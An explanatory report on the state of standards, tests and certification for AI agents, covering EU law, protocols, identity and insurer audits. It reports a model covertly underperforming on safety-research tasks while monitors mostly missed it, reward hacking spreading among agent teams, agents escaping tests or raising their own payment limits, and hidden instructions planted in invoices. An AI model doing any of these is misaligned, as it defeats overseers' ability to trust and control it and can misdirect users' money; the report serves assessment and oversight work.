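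The description of a task can change the result even if the task stays the same. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it presented the work as capabilities research. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts but did not find its exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, so a laboratory can't assume that wording neutral for one model will be neutral for the next. The finding is about safety research and doesn't establish that agents do worse in safety tests. Even so, a test method would have to specify the description of the task as carefully as the task itself.

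Test material also becomes less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, was once a leading measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that it had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). If a test accepts only the original programmer's solution, an agent that saw that solution in training and reproduces it will pass, while an agent that works out a different correct solution will fail.

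τ-bench's airline tasks had errors too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 because other researchers had found mistakes in the rest, and the agents were significantly more accurate on the clean tasks. A supplier that failed a certification test based on all 50 would have had good grounds to complain.

### When does it become a different agent?

An agent's behaviour can change over time without anyone deciding to change it, which engineers call behavioural drift. For example, a recruitment agent may keep notes on which applicants a manager rejects. After a few months, the agent may infer from these notes that graduates of a certain college "rarely fit" and start ranking them lower, even though the software's version number hasn't changed.

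Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the provider must know whether this counts as a "substantial modification", which would require a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose.

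Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, distinguish three cases when considering whether an agent has been substantially modified. Choosing among documented tools or using information from the current session is not a substantial modification if the provider anticipated, tested and documented it. An agent that updates its model by learning from use may be substantially modified if the assessment did not cover this. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which the agent finds new ways to combine its tools or gradually changes its behaviour because of what it has stored. In the recruitment example, the provider foresaw that the agent would take notes but did not foresee this particular note.

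In the European Commission's guide to product rules, the test for a software update is whether it changed the product in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, whether the hazard changed or the risk increased, and whether somebody then supplied the modified product or put it into service. Nannini and colleagues point out that this test suits updates with a date. An agent's notes accumulate slowly, so the change has no date, and nobody supplies the product again.

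They conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents on the EU market if the agents' behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. The provider of such an agent can't tell ordinary variation between runs from a real change, so it can't show that the agent still behaves as it did when it was assessed. They recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassessing it if the difference exceeds a defined limit.

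The reasoning is persuasive, but the conclusion applies only to high-risk uses, and the EU has since postponed most of the relevant duties to December 2027 or later. The conclusion also does not rule out agents whose drift the provider can trace or prevent, for example by clearing their memory after each task.

Detecting drift takes a lot of data, though. Suppose the invoice firm's agent makes mistakes on 1% of its 500 invoices a month, or about five, and the firm sets an alarm to go off at ten or more mistakes in a month. The alarm would go off by chance in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubled to 2%, the alarm would still fail to go off in nearly half of months. These figures assume the firm notices every mistake.

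### Cheating that spreads

These difficulties arise even with a single agent. Companies increasingly use agents in teams, and how an agent behaves alone may not reliably predict how it behaves with other agents.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to select only the striking results. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

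A laboratory that tested these agents one at a time could correctly report that they rarely cheat, but its certificate would be very weak evidence of how they behave in a team. The rates may differ in a firm's ordinary work, but a standard for agents that work together would need at least a test with a badly behaved teammate.

Such a test can't cover every team. If ten suppliers each sell one agent, there are 45 possible pairs. With four versions of each agent in use, there are 780 pairs, and groups of three add many more combinations.

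Pan and colleagues cite two other effects. In some hierarchies, agents complete more tasks when each task passes through more of them, but they also break more of their authorisation rules. A test that measured only completion would give a higher score to the longer chain. Agents based on the same model also tend to fail on the same cases, which makes them poor checks on one another.

### Agents with few tools

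Many of these problems come from giving an agent a broad job, and a narrow agent may avoid them. Hong and colleagues found checkable rules for the whole agent in five benchmarks, all for agents in a particular field, and in none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents. An airline agent that can only look up and change bookings can do harm in only a limited number of ways, so its designers can list them. One rule, for example, is that the agent must not cancel a trip that the passenger has already partly flown. Code outside the model can enforce many rules of this kind.

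The supplier of the invoice agent could make it easier to assess in the same way, by fixing the version of the model, clearing the memory after every invoice, and providing only a document reader and a payment tool. The agent would then stay the same between tests and have little opportunity to drift. But it would be less useful. It would never learn that a certain builder's sevens look like ones, and it would miss every improvement to the model until the laboratory had tested the new version.

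A narrow job makes it possible to write good rules for an agent, which is a good reason to doubt that agents in general are impossible to assess. But someone still has to write them, and 20 of the 25 benchmarks for agents in particular fields lacked checkable rules for the whole agent. A narrow agent may also read documents from strangers, who can write anything in them.

Koch and Wellbrock suggest four questions for deciding whether software can enforce a rule while an agent is working. Can the software observe the relevant event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough to automate? Can the software intervene in time? And can records show afterwards whether the agent followed the rule? "Pay only accounts on the approved list" does well on all four. "Do not damage our relationship with suppliers" is too vague to automate, so a person has to judge each case. An invoice agent can work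 mostly under rules like the first, whereas an office assistant with email, a browser and a company credit card would need many more like the second.

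## Which standards for agents exist, and how far has each got?

Standards writers have got furthest on how agents connect to tools and how they show whom they act for. For example, an invoice agent needs a way to call the payment tool, and the bank needs to know whose agent is calling, before software can enforce a rule such as "pay only accounts on the approved list". Standards writers have mostly produced advice, drafts and plans on whether an agent behaves safely once it is connected.

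### Connecting an agent to its tools

The Linux Foundation hosts open-source projects, now including the two main protocols for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started, connects agents to one another. With A2A, an agent can find another company's agent and read a signed description of what that agent can do.

The current version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the software kits for using MCP, four times as many as at the start of the year. There are fewer users than downloads because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, but MCP would be widely used even if the number of users were a small fraction of that figure.

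MCP's maintainers also run it much like an established standard. They froze the text of the new version in May and gave developers about ten weeks to try it, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement. They must wait at least twelve months between deciding to drop a feature and removing it. A proposed change to the standard can't become final until the project's conformance suite, a set of automated tests, includes a matching test. New requirements therefore come with a test method, which most AI standards lack.

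Some of the requirements are easy to assess. An agent may log in to many services, and an attacker who controls one of them could trick the agent's software into sending that service a credential meant for another. The new version requires the software to check which login server issued a response. A tester can send a response that names the wrong server and see whether the software rejects it. The software may still accept a response that names no server, but the maintainers expect to forbid this later.

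None of these tests shows that an agent behaves safely. The July version of MCP no longer keeps track of a session between an agent and a tool. Instead, a tool can give the model an identifier, such as a number for a batch of payments, which the model includes in later requests. Suppose the invoice agent is working on two batches and sends the number of the wrong one. The request is valid, so the tool carries it out and the firm pays the wrong suppliers, even though every program has followed MCP exactly. A tester would need the invoices and the firm's instructions to know that the request was a mistake, and a protocol's conformance tests don't use them.

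Model Context Protocol (2025), the previous version of the specification, lists security principles such as getting the user's consent, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It says that developers "should" build consent and access controls into their own applications. Because "should" marks a recommendation, a developer who leaves out the consent screen can still claim to follow the protocol.

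### The IETF's vote

In a draft written for the IETF, Sarker (2026) points out that neither MCP nor A2A defines how agents find each other across organisations, or how one agent can prove that another passed it a permission. The IETF has spent a year deciding whether to fill such technical gaps.

The IETF's work on agent communication began with an informal meeting in Montreal in November 2025, attended by 125 people in person and about as many online. One of the two organisers later argued in the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) that agents need standards for communicating with tools and other agents, because these exchanges often cross company boundaries. The organiser thought communication between people and agents mostly doesn't need standards, because each agent's maker can design its own way of handling it. A session in March 2026 compared the many existing efforts and, according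 to the Internet Society, was not meant to form a working group.

A session meant to form a group on agent communication protocols took place in Vienna on 23 July. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records a show of hands of 154 to 51 in favour of a group, but participants rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. While 137 people were willing to write or review drafts, only 42 were willing to implement the result.

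A show of hands at the IETF does not bind anyone, so Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, is wrong to report that the group "was chartered with strong consensus". The chairs took the results of the show of hands to a mailing list, where participants were to go on revising the charter.

Some objectors wanted a definition of "agent" first. Others asked why the developers of MCP and A2A, who already handle context at large scale, would rebuild their work on a new layer. The timing was also awkward, because the proposal centred on a protocol for sessions and MCP was about to remove its own session support. Stephen Farrell worried that the permissions agents would pass around are very complicated, and that nobody had shown how to handle them safely.

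The draft charter put the "behavioral security" of agents out of scope. Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol could at least carry audit signals to help applications detect misuse. This seems a sensible middle position, because network engineers have no special knowledge of which payments an agent should make, but they can make sure that a record of each payment request stays intact as it passes between two companies. An assessor would need that record.

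### Whose agent is it?

Suppose the firm's finance manager gives the invoice agent her own bank password. The bank's records will then show her making every payment, so nobody can tell later which ones she approved. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes this kind of sharing as common and recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 22% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 46% ran them on shared keys.

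Much of what the firm needs already exists. OAuth 2.0, a standard that predates AI agents, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. SPIFFE gives a running program a short-lived certificate after checking where it is running. In NIST's view, both work for agents inside a company. Work on standards for consumers' agents, which shops and banks do not control, is at an early stage. NIST adds that there may be no standards on how often an agent should ask a person for approval. People who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading.

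Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards and other documents on identity. They considered only SPIFFE, together with the IETF's related WIMSE work, ready for production. They rated OAuth, MCP, A2A and two newer proposals as partial solutions. SAML, an older standard for logging in through a browser, failed because it assumes a person is present.

The hardest problem they describe is delegation through several agents. Suppose the manager allows the invoice agent to pay up to €10,000, and the agent passes a foreign invoice to a currency broker's agent, which passes part of the job to a third agent. Each step should narrow the permission. OAuth handles the first step well, but no standard in use lets the bank check the whole chain back to the manager.

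Otsuka and colleagues say this is one of five gaps that more engineering alone will not close. The other four concern the integrity of an agent's identity, weak and opaque governance, whether organisations can keep such a system running, and how to check that an action matches what the user meant. They conclude that identity for agents needs a fresh design because systems built for people cannot be adapted. NIST's bloggers take nearly the opposite view and call today's identity standards the foundation for future protocols.

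The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because NIST also recommends SPIFFE, the one approach that Otsuka and colleagues rate as ready. SPIFFE was built for programs rather than people. NIST's approach should be enough for an invoice agent that deals only with its own firm and one bank, but the case for a new design is stronger when agents hire other agents. Even a perfect credential would not show how an agent will behave. Otsuka and colleagues write that a certificate of this kind "authenticates the container and not the content", so a bank could verify an agent's identity and still pay a fraudster at its request.

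Several groups are working on the missing pieces. AIMS, a draft that combines existing standards into a system for managing agents' identities, still lacked its security sections when one group of authors submitted it in April. By December it was part of the IETF's WIMSE working group, according to *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026). Two further proposals, from different authors, are both called AAuth, so a buyer whose contract requires support for AAuth would have to specify which one. Rosenberg and White's would extend OAuth. Hardt's takes a different approach and has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard.

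The OpenID Foundation's group on AI identity also answered a request from NIST for advice on securing agents (*Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, 2026).

NIST's own project is less advanced than these drafts. In February, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It consists largely of questions, such as what information an agent's identity must include, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how an organisation should revoke an agent's keys. The centre has since released a summary of the replies and opened an online collection of resources. A second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. But on the project's page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*,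 the NCCoE still describes a "potential" project and invites views on its scope and value.

### Threat lists and security controls

OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first entry, "agent goal hijack", covers the hidden instructions in the firm's invoices. Other entries include misused tools and poisoned memory, and each gives advice on reducing the risk. Otsuka and colleagues consider the list sound in concept but too general to give practitioners concrete controls.

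The OWASP Top 10 is still useful for planning tests, because a laboratory that had tried only hidden instructions would see nine other headings to cover. But it can't support a claim of conformity, because a supplier could say it has "addressed the OWASP Top 10" whether it ran thousands of attacks under each heading or only discussed them in a meeting.

NIST is drafting a more detailed vocabulary. On 9 November it released a new version of its classification of attacks on machine learning, focused on agents, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026, email announcement). The document defines terms and sets no requirements, but shared definitions would remove one reason for laboratories to report different rates for the same agent.

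NIST's planned control overlays would be closer to a checkable standard. They draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which American federal agencies must use. Each overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents working together.

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, puts agents in the final volume. NIST intended to issue drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline, which covers predictive AI, and the only change NIST had announced there since January was the project's new name.

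The agent overlays may be worth waiting for because they would bring agents into a working system of assessment. NIST already publishes procedures for checking the controls in SP 800-53, and many assessors use them on government computer systems. However, an overlay would focus on protecting information and users from security failures, so an agent that misreads a builder's handwriting and pays the wrong amount could still pass.

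### What NIST has published since February

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

- helping industry to develop standards for agents, and keeping American leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols that outside communities develop and maintain
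- research on the security and identity of agents.

Under the first pillar, NIST looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines. Under the second, the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source projects. The third includes security evaluations that, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), should help consumers compare agents. This aim is the most ambitious because it depends on comparable test results.

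The announcement promised research, guidelines and other deliverables "in the months ahead". It also mentioned the consultations on security and identity, and listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. NIST has since published the identity material and the draft on attacks, but it does not present all its work on agents as part of the initiative.

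Its most concrete document on agents appeared in October, after several agents had broken out of their tests that year. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

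The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. If the invoice agent raised its own payment limit to finish its work faster, that would be a control incident. If it did so because a fraudster had hidden that instruction in an invoice, it would not be. The distinction is useful because the two cases need different remedies, but a firm that missed the hidden instruction would mistake the fraud for agent misbehavior.

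Some of the practices are nearly assessable. An assessor could check whether a developer limits an agent's network access to a list of approved addresses, has tested its controls with both people and AI, and has run drills. But the approved list is required only "where possible", and the practices don't specify how quickly a developer must be able to stop an agent. The agencies also ask each organisation to write its own severity scale, so two developers could both follow the practices and report very different numbers of serious incidents.

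NIST's publications on agents so far consist of advice, definitions and questions, even though the first pillar is about standards. None sets a pass mark, which is unsurprising because NIST is not a regulator and ten months is a short time to develop a standard.

### Singapore and China

Singapore moved earlier, with its cybersecurity agency issuing guidance on securing agents in October 2025. In January 2026 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework has four parts: limiting an agent's risks before deployment, keeping people accountable for the agent, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

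A company that followed the first part would decide, before switching an agent on, which tools and data it may use, much as the firm did with its payment tool. This is good advice, and a buyer could ask for the written decision. But the framework is voluntary and leaves the limits to each organisation, so one company could cap its agent at €10,000 and another at €10 million, and both could have followed it.

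In China, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, produced a draft guide on agents in April 2026. A guide carries much less force than China's mandatory standards, which already include one on labelling AI-generated content. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent could meet the EU's transparency rules and still break China's labelling rules. A company that sells an agent in both markets may therefore have to configure and test it twice.

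### Agents in international and European standards

SC 42, the international committee on AI, defined "AI agent" in 2022, before today's agents existed. Its standard ISO/IEC 22989 describes an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which is broad enough that a thermostat arguably qualifies. The definition does not mention tools, permissions or memory, the features that make current agents hard to assess. SC 42's general standards also apply to companies that make agents. For example, an auditor can certify the invoice agent's supplier against ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard has no control written for a system that can spend the customer's money.

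The European position is similar. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act does not treat agents as a separate category, because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them. A recruitment agent will therefore have to meet the same requirements as any other high-risk system when those requirements take effect in December 2027. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage". It has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract to evaluate the safety and security of agents.

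Agents are not one of the ten areas in which the Commission requested harmonised standards either. Any provisions specific to agents have to come from the committee's drafts on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, which were all unfinished in October.

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, want the Commission to make sure that it does. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, they argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, and they name three priorities for the standards.

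Under the Act's human oversight requirement, a person should be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that an agent may have no safe state to return to. If someone stopped the invoice agent after 40 of 100 payments, those 40 would already have gone out, and a second agent that started the batch again might pay them twice. A standard could address this by requiring a record of completed actions and a delay before irreversible ones, both of which an assessor could check.

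The Act's rules on data assume a fixed dataset that the provider can examine before the system goes into use, but an agent keeps collecting information as it works. The standards would have to specify what a provider must check when data arrive during use, for example from a customer's inbox.

The third is accuracy and robustness in open-ended work. Gardhouse and Oueslati give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. No single allocation is correct, so a provider would have to choose what counts as an error before declaring an accuracy figure.

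Their criticism of the Act's cybersecurity rules is less convincing. They say the attacks the Act lists, such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples, are familiar threats that do not cover hidden instructions. But Article 15 describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, and an invoice with hidden text fits that description quite well. The cybersecurity standard could name the attack and specify a test for it without a change to the law.

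The Commission and its critics both accept that the Act covers agents, but they disagree on whether that is enough. Until the standards are final, providers have to work out for themselves what the Act's general terms mean for a system that plans its own steps.

### A certificate from an insurer

A private company has gone further than the public bodies in one respect, by offering certificates for individual agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched publicly in 2025, insures businesses against losses their agents cause. It also wrote AIUC-1, a standard with requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

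Certification combines an audit with tests. The auditor examines the company's policies and safeguards, as in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Outside testers attack the agent to look for problems such as harmful answers, invented facts and improper use of tools. They repeat the tests at least every three months, which suits agents because they can change a lot in a year. Schellman, an American audit firm that also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, was the first to carry out the audits.

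AIUC-1 requires the tests but sets no single maximum failure rate for all agents. A buyer of a certified invoice agent should therefore ask for the test report, which would show how many hidden instructions the agent obeyed and whether the tests included invoices.

Several parties have a stake in the audit's result. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and sells the insurance, and the company seeking the certificate pays for the audit. In the helmet system, by contrast, accreditation bodies with no stake in helmets decide which laboratories are competent.

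Insurers have a reason to be strict, because they pay when a certified product fails. Fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s for this reason, and it became one of the world's best-known testing organisations. The incentive is weaker for a new insurer, which needs customers immediately and may not see large claims for years. It is also limited to losses that the policy covers. If an AI recruitment agent rejected good applicants from one college, few of them would find out, and the insurer would probably pay nothing.

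### Scoring the documents

For each document whose text is settled, the table gives a score on each of the six elements of an assessable requirement. The last column shows whether accredited assessors exist. "Partly" means the document addresses an element but leaves important choices to its users. Each score applies to the document's own subject, listed in the second column.

| Document | What a pass would be about | Object | Property | Test method | Threshold | Decision rule | Validity over time | Accredited assessors |
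|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 version | Messages between an agent and its tools | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A2A | Messages between agents | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE | Who is calling, and with what permission | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| OWASP Top 10 | Attention to known risks | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
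| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | How a developer handles incidents | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Singapore's framework | How an organisation governs its agents | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| AIUC-1 | A company's safeguards and tests of its agent | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No, AIUC approves them |

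The protocols score "yes" on thresholds because a message either follows the specification or doesn't. MCP scores only "partly" on test method because the rule that every change needs a test is new and does not apply to everything already in the specification.

The documents missing from the table were all unfinished when last reported. AIMS, both versions of AAuth, TC260's guide, NIST's classification of attacks and the relevant EU standards were drafts, and NIST had not yet drafted its overlays for agents.

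Agents have standards, and developers can test against at least some of them. MCP has dated versions, automated tests and a policy on withdrawing features, and companies have used OAuth for over a decade. Both are mature by any ordinary measure. They lack accredited assessors, but that matters little when a developer can run the tests and anyone can repeat them.

Standards for agents' behaviour are immature. AIUC-1 is the only document in the table that involves testing what an agent does with its powers, and it sets no common threshold. ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one with accredited assessors, but they assess the company rather than the agent. No document in the table combines a limit on an agent's behaviour with a published method for measuring it and an independently accredited laboratory to apply that method, as the helmet rule does for head acceleration.

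The firm could still cite several of these documents in its purchase agreement. It could require the July version of MCP for the payment tool, a separate OAuth credential for the agent and a test plan that covers OWASP's ten headings. It could also ask for an AIUC-1 certificate with the test report attached. The firm would have to supply the 1% limit on hidden instructions and the test for it itself.

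## Should agent standards be written now or later?

A committee that wrote a standard for invoice agents today would have to choose test attacks that fraudsters may abandon next year. If it waited, every other buyer would have to repeat the firm's work, often with less expertise. The best time to write a standard may differ between its parts. Engineers could probably agree soon on how an agent should record its payments, but a limit on how often an agent can be fooled depends on tests that don't work well yet.

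### Arguments for waiting

Benchmarks for agents still contain errors, and laboratories can disagree about whether an agent cheated. A standard that adopts one of today's tests could keep it in use long after researchers find a better one.

Something like this happened with Wi-Fi. The original 1997 standard included an encryption method called WEP, and in 2001 cryptographers showed that an eavesdropper could work out its key. The engineers' association IEEE finished a full replacement in 2004, but many shops kept their old equipment. Thieves who began stealing data from the American retailer TJX in 2005 probably got in through shop networks that used WEP. TJX later counted at least 45.7 million stolen card numbers.

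Delaying WEP might not have helped, because many of the networks that used it would have had no encryption at all. Most of the harm came from its long use after 2001, which is a reason to plan, before publishing a standard, how to withdraw it. Some of the researchers who broke WEP argued that more public review could have caught its flaws.

Established companies can use a standard to keep competitors out. In 1980, members of the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code much of the United States adopts as law, were due to vote on allowing plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. It failed by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust law. The code was already more than eighty years old in 1980, so companies can use a mature standard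 to block competitors as well as a new one.

The last worry about writing standards now is that they could create false confidence. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and about 300,000 women had received its implants by the time inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. A certification body had visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 to check its quality system, but it announced every visit in advance and never inspected the implants. The European rules dated from 1993, so they were hardly premature. The certificate misled buyers because it covered less than they thought. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could mislead an agent's buyers in the same way, and delaying agent standards would not prevent that.

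### Arguments for acting now

Companies already use AI agents, so their customers bear the risks while committees debate standards. American factories likewise used steam boilers before there was a national safety code. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote rules for boilers in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. Engineers still understood little about how cracks grow in metal, so they required boilers to be about five times as strong as the working pressure demanded.

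A large safety margin can therefore make up for incomplete science. It works less well against fraud, because a fraudster, unlike steam in a boiler, can look for the weakest point and try again. The closest equivalent for an agent is a limit in the payment tool, which applies no matter what the fraudster writes.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give another reason for urgency in *Distributional AGI Safety*, which is mainly about groups of agents that together become more capable than any one member. They argue that if protocols such as MCP make agents almost effortless to connect, the agent economy could grow complex faster than anyone builds the safety infrastructure for it. This is a forecast, but the protocols are already much more developed than the standards for agent behaviour.

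Courts also need a benchmark for judging a supplier's conduct, though it doesn't have to be a standard. In 1928 two American tugs lost their coal barges in a gale. They had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings that had sent other tugs into shelter. No law required radios and few tug owners provided them, but an appeals court held the tugs' owners liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The ruling was fair to the owners of the coal, but it came four years after the loss and left other shipowners to guess which device a judge would expect next. A standard would make such cases more predictable, but a weak one would also give careless suppliers a defence.

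Without formal standards, leading vendors' practices tend to become the norm. Netscape, which made an early web browser, released an encryption protocol called SSL in 1995 so that people could shop online. The IETF's own standard, published in 1999, changed SSL only slightly and kept a weakness that researchers used in 2011 to break into supposedly secure sessions.

Still, online shoppers had encryption four years earlier than they would have if everyone had waited for the IETF. Vendors' practice is a reasonable starting point for a standard when the vendor wants the same result as the user, as Netscape did. It is a worse starting point for pass marks, because an agent's supplier benefits from a low pass mark.

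### Why committees are slow

ISO's rules require consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial issue. One determined delegation can therefore hold up a clause for months. The experts serve ISO as volunteers, paid by their employers, and most have other work to do between meetings.

ISO's ballots and comment periods also normally take at least 40 weeks in total, not counting the time needed to write the text or any second draft. National members get 12 weeks to vote on a proposal for a new standard, at least 8 to comment on a committee draft, 12 to vote on the enquiry draft and 8 to vote on the final text. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years.

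European standards for use with EU laws take longer. A Commission evaluation, summarised in the Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025), found that taking part in standards work was still costly for experts. The Commission had set out to simplify the procedure but added steps after the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

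AI developers move much faster than standards bodies. When the Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was two months old. By the time the Commission cited the first of those standards in October 2026, OpenAI had finished GPT-6.1 Astra and decided not to release it. If the length of tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 500-fold in the three years ISO needs for a typical standard. The trend may not last, but a committee that starts writing a standard now is writing it for agents its members have never seen.

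A standard doesn't have to change with every model, though. The 300 g limit on head acceleration in bicycle helmet tests has outlasted many helmet designs because it doesn't depend on how the helmet is built. A limit on misdirected payments could last as well, if someone other than the full committee could update the test attacks.

### The plan to cut six years to four

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on European standardisation, which it estimates would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Standards bodies would have clearer deadlines, and other organisations could contribute to urgent or highly specialised technical work. Companies could use interim documents to support a claim of conformity before the full standard was ready. The Commission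 could also make more use of specifications written outside the European system, under certain conditions.

The last two changes matter most for agents. Much of the relevant expertise is in groups such as the IETF and the maintainers of MCP, and an interim test method could be useful long before a committee agreed on a threshold. But Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. Even if they passed it in 2027 and the Commission requested agent standards the same day, a four-year project would finish in 2031, years after the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

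The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use common specifications, which KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* describes as legal acts that the Commission can adopt if the standards bodies deliver unsatisfactory standards or none. Adopting them would be quicker, but the Commission would lose some of the standards committees' practical knowledge. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade board, warned in *Common Specifications* that extending their use before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications under the AI Act but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

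### What speed costs

Part of a draft's time in committee goes to letting outsiders read it and object. CEN and CENELEC removed one chance to do so when they let late AI drafts skip the final vote. Outsiders could already see little of the work before the public enquiry because, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) points out, all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

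Standards committees make value judgments as well as technical choices. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, gives the example of prEN 18283, a draft standard on testing AI systems for bias, which opened for public comment in October. Dutch and French equality bodies have both found that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements discriminated by gender. A committee writing a standard on bias has to decide how large a gap between men and women counts as unfair. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) argues on behalf of European consumer groups that standards bodies should not define ethical values and fundamental rights.

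Critics say that large companies dominate standards committees. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) write in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* that civil society groups and academics are under-represented and often have only observer status. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, took a similar complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted JTC 21, the European AI committee, to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

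The European Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21's experts, citing a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group. The Commission added that the work needs industry's expertise, and that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

The questionnaire doesn't settle who dominates, because its results are on a platform that requires a login, and the "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, the people whose interests the complainant wanted disclosed. A count of experts also doesn't show who has time to write the drafts. The Commission has no official figures, and the committee's membership list doesn't give professional affiliations. The critics may be right, but neither they nor the committee can prove their case from public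 records.

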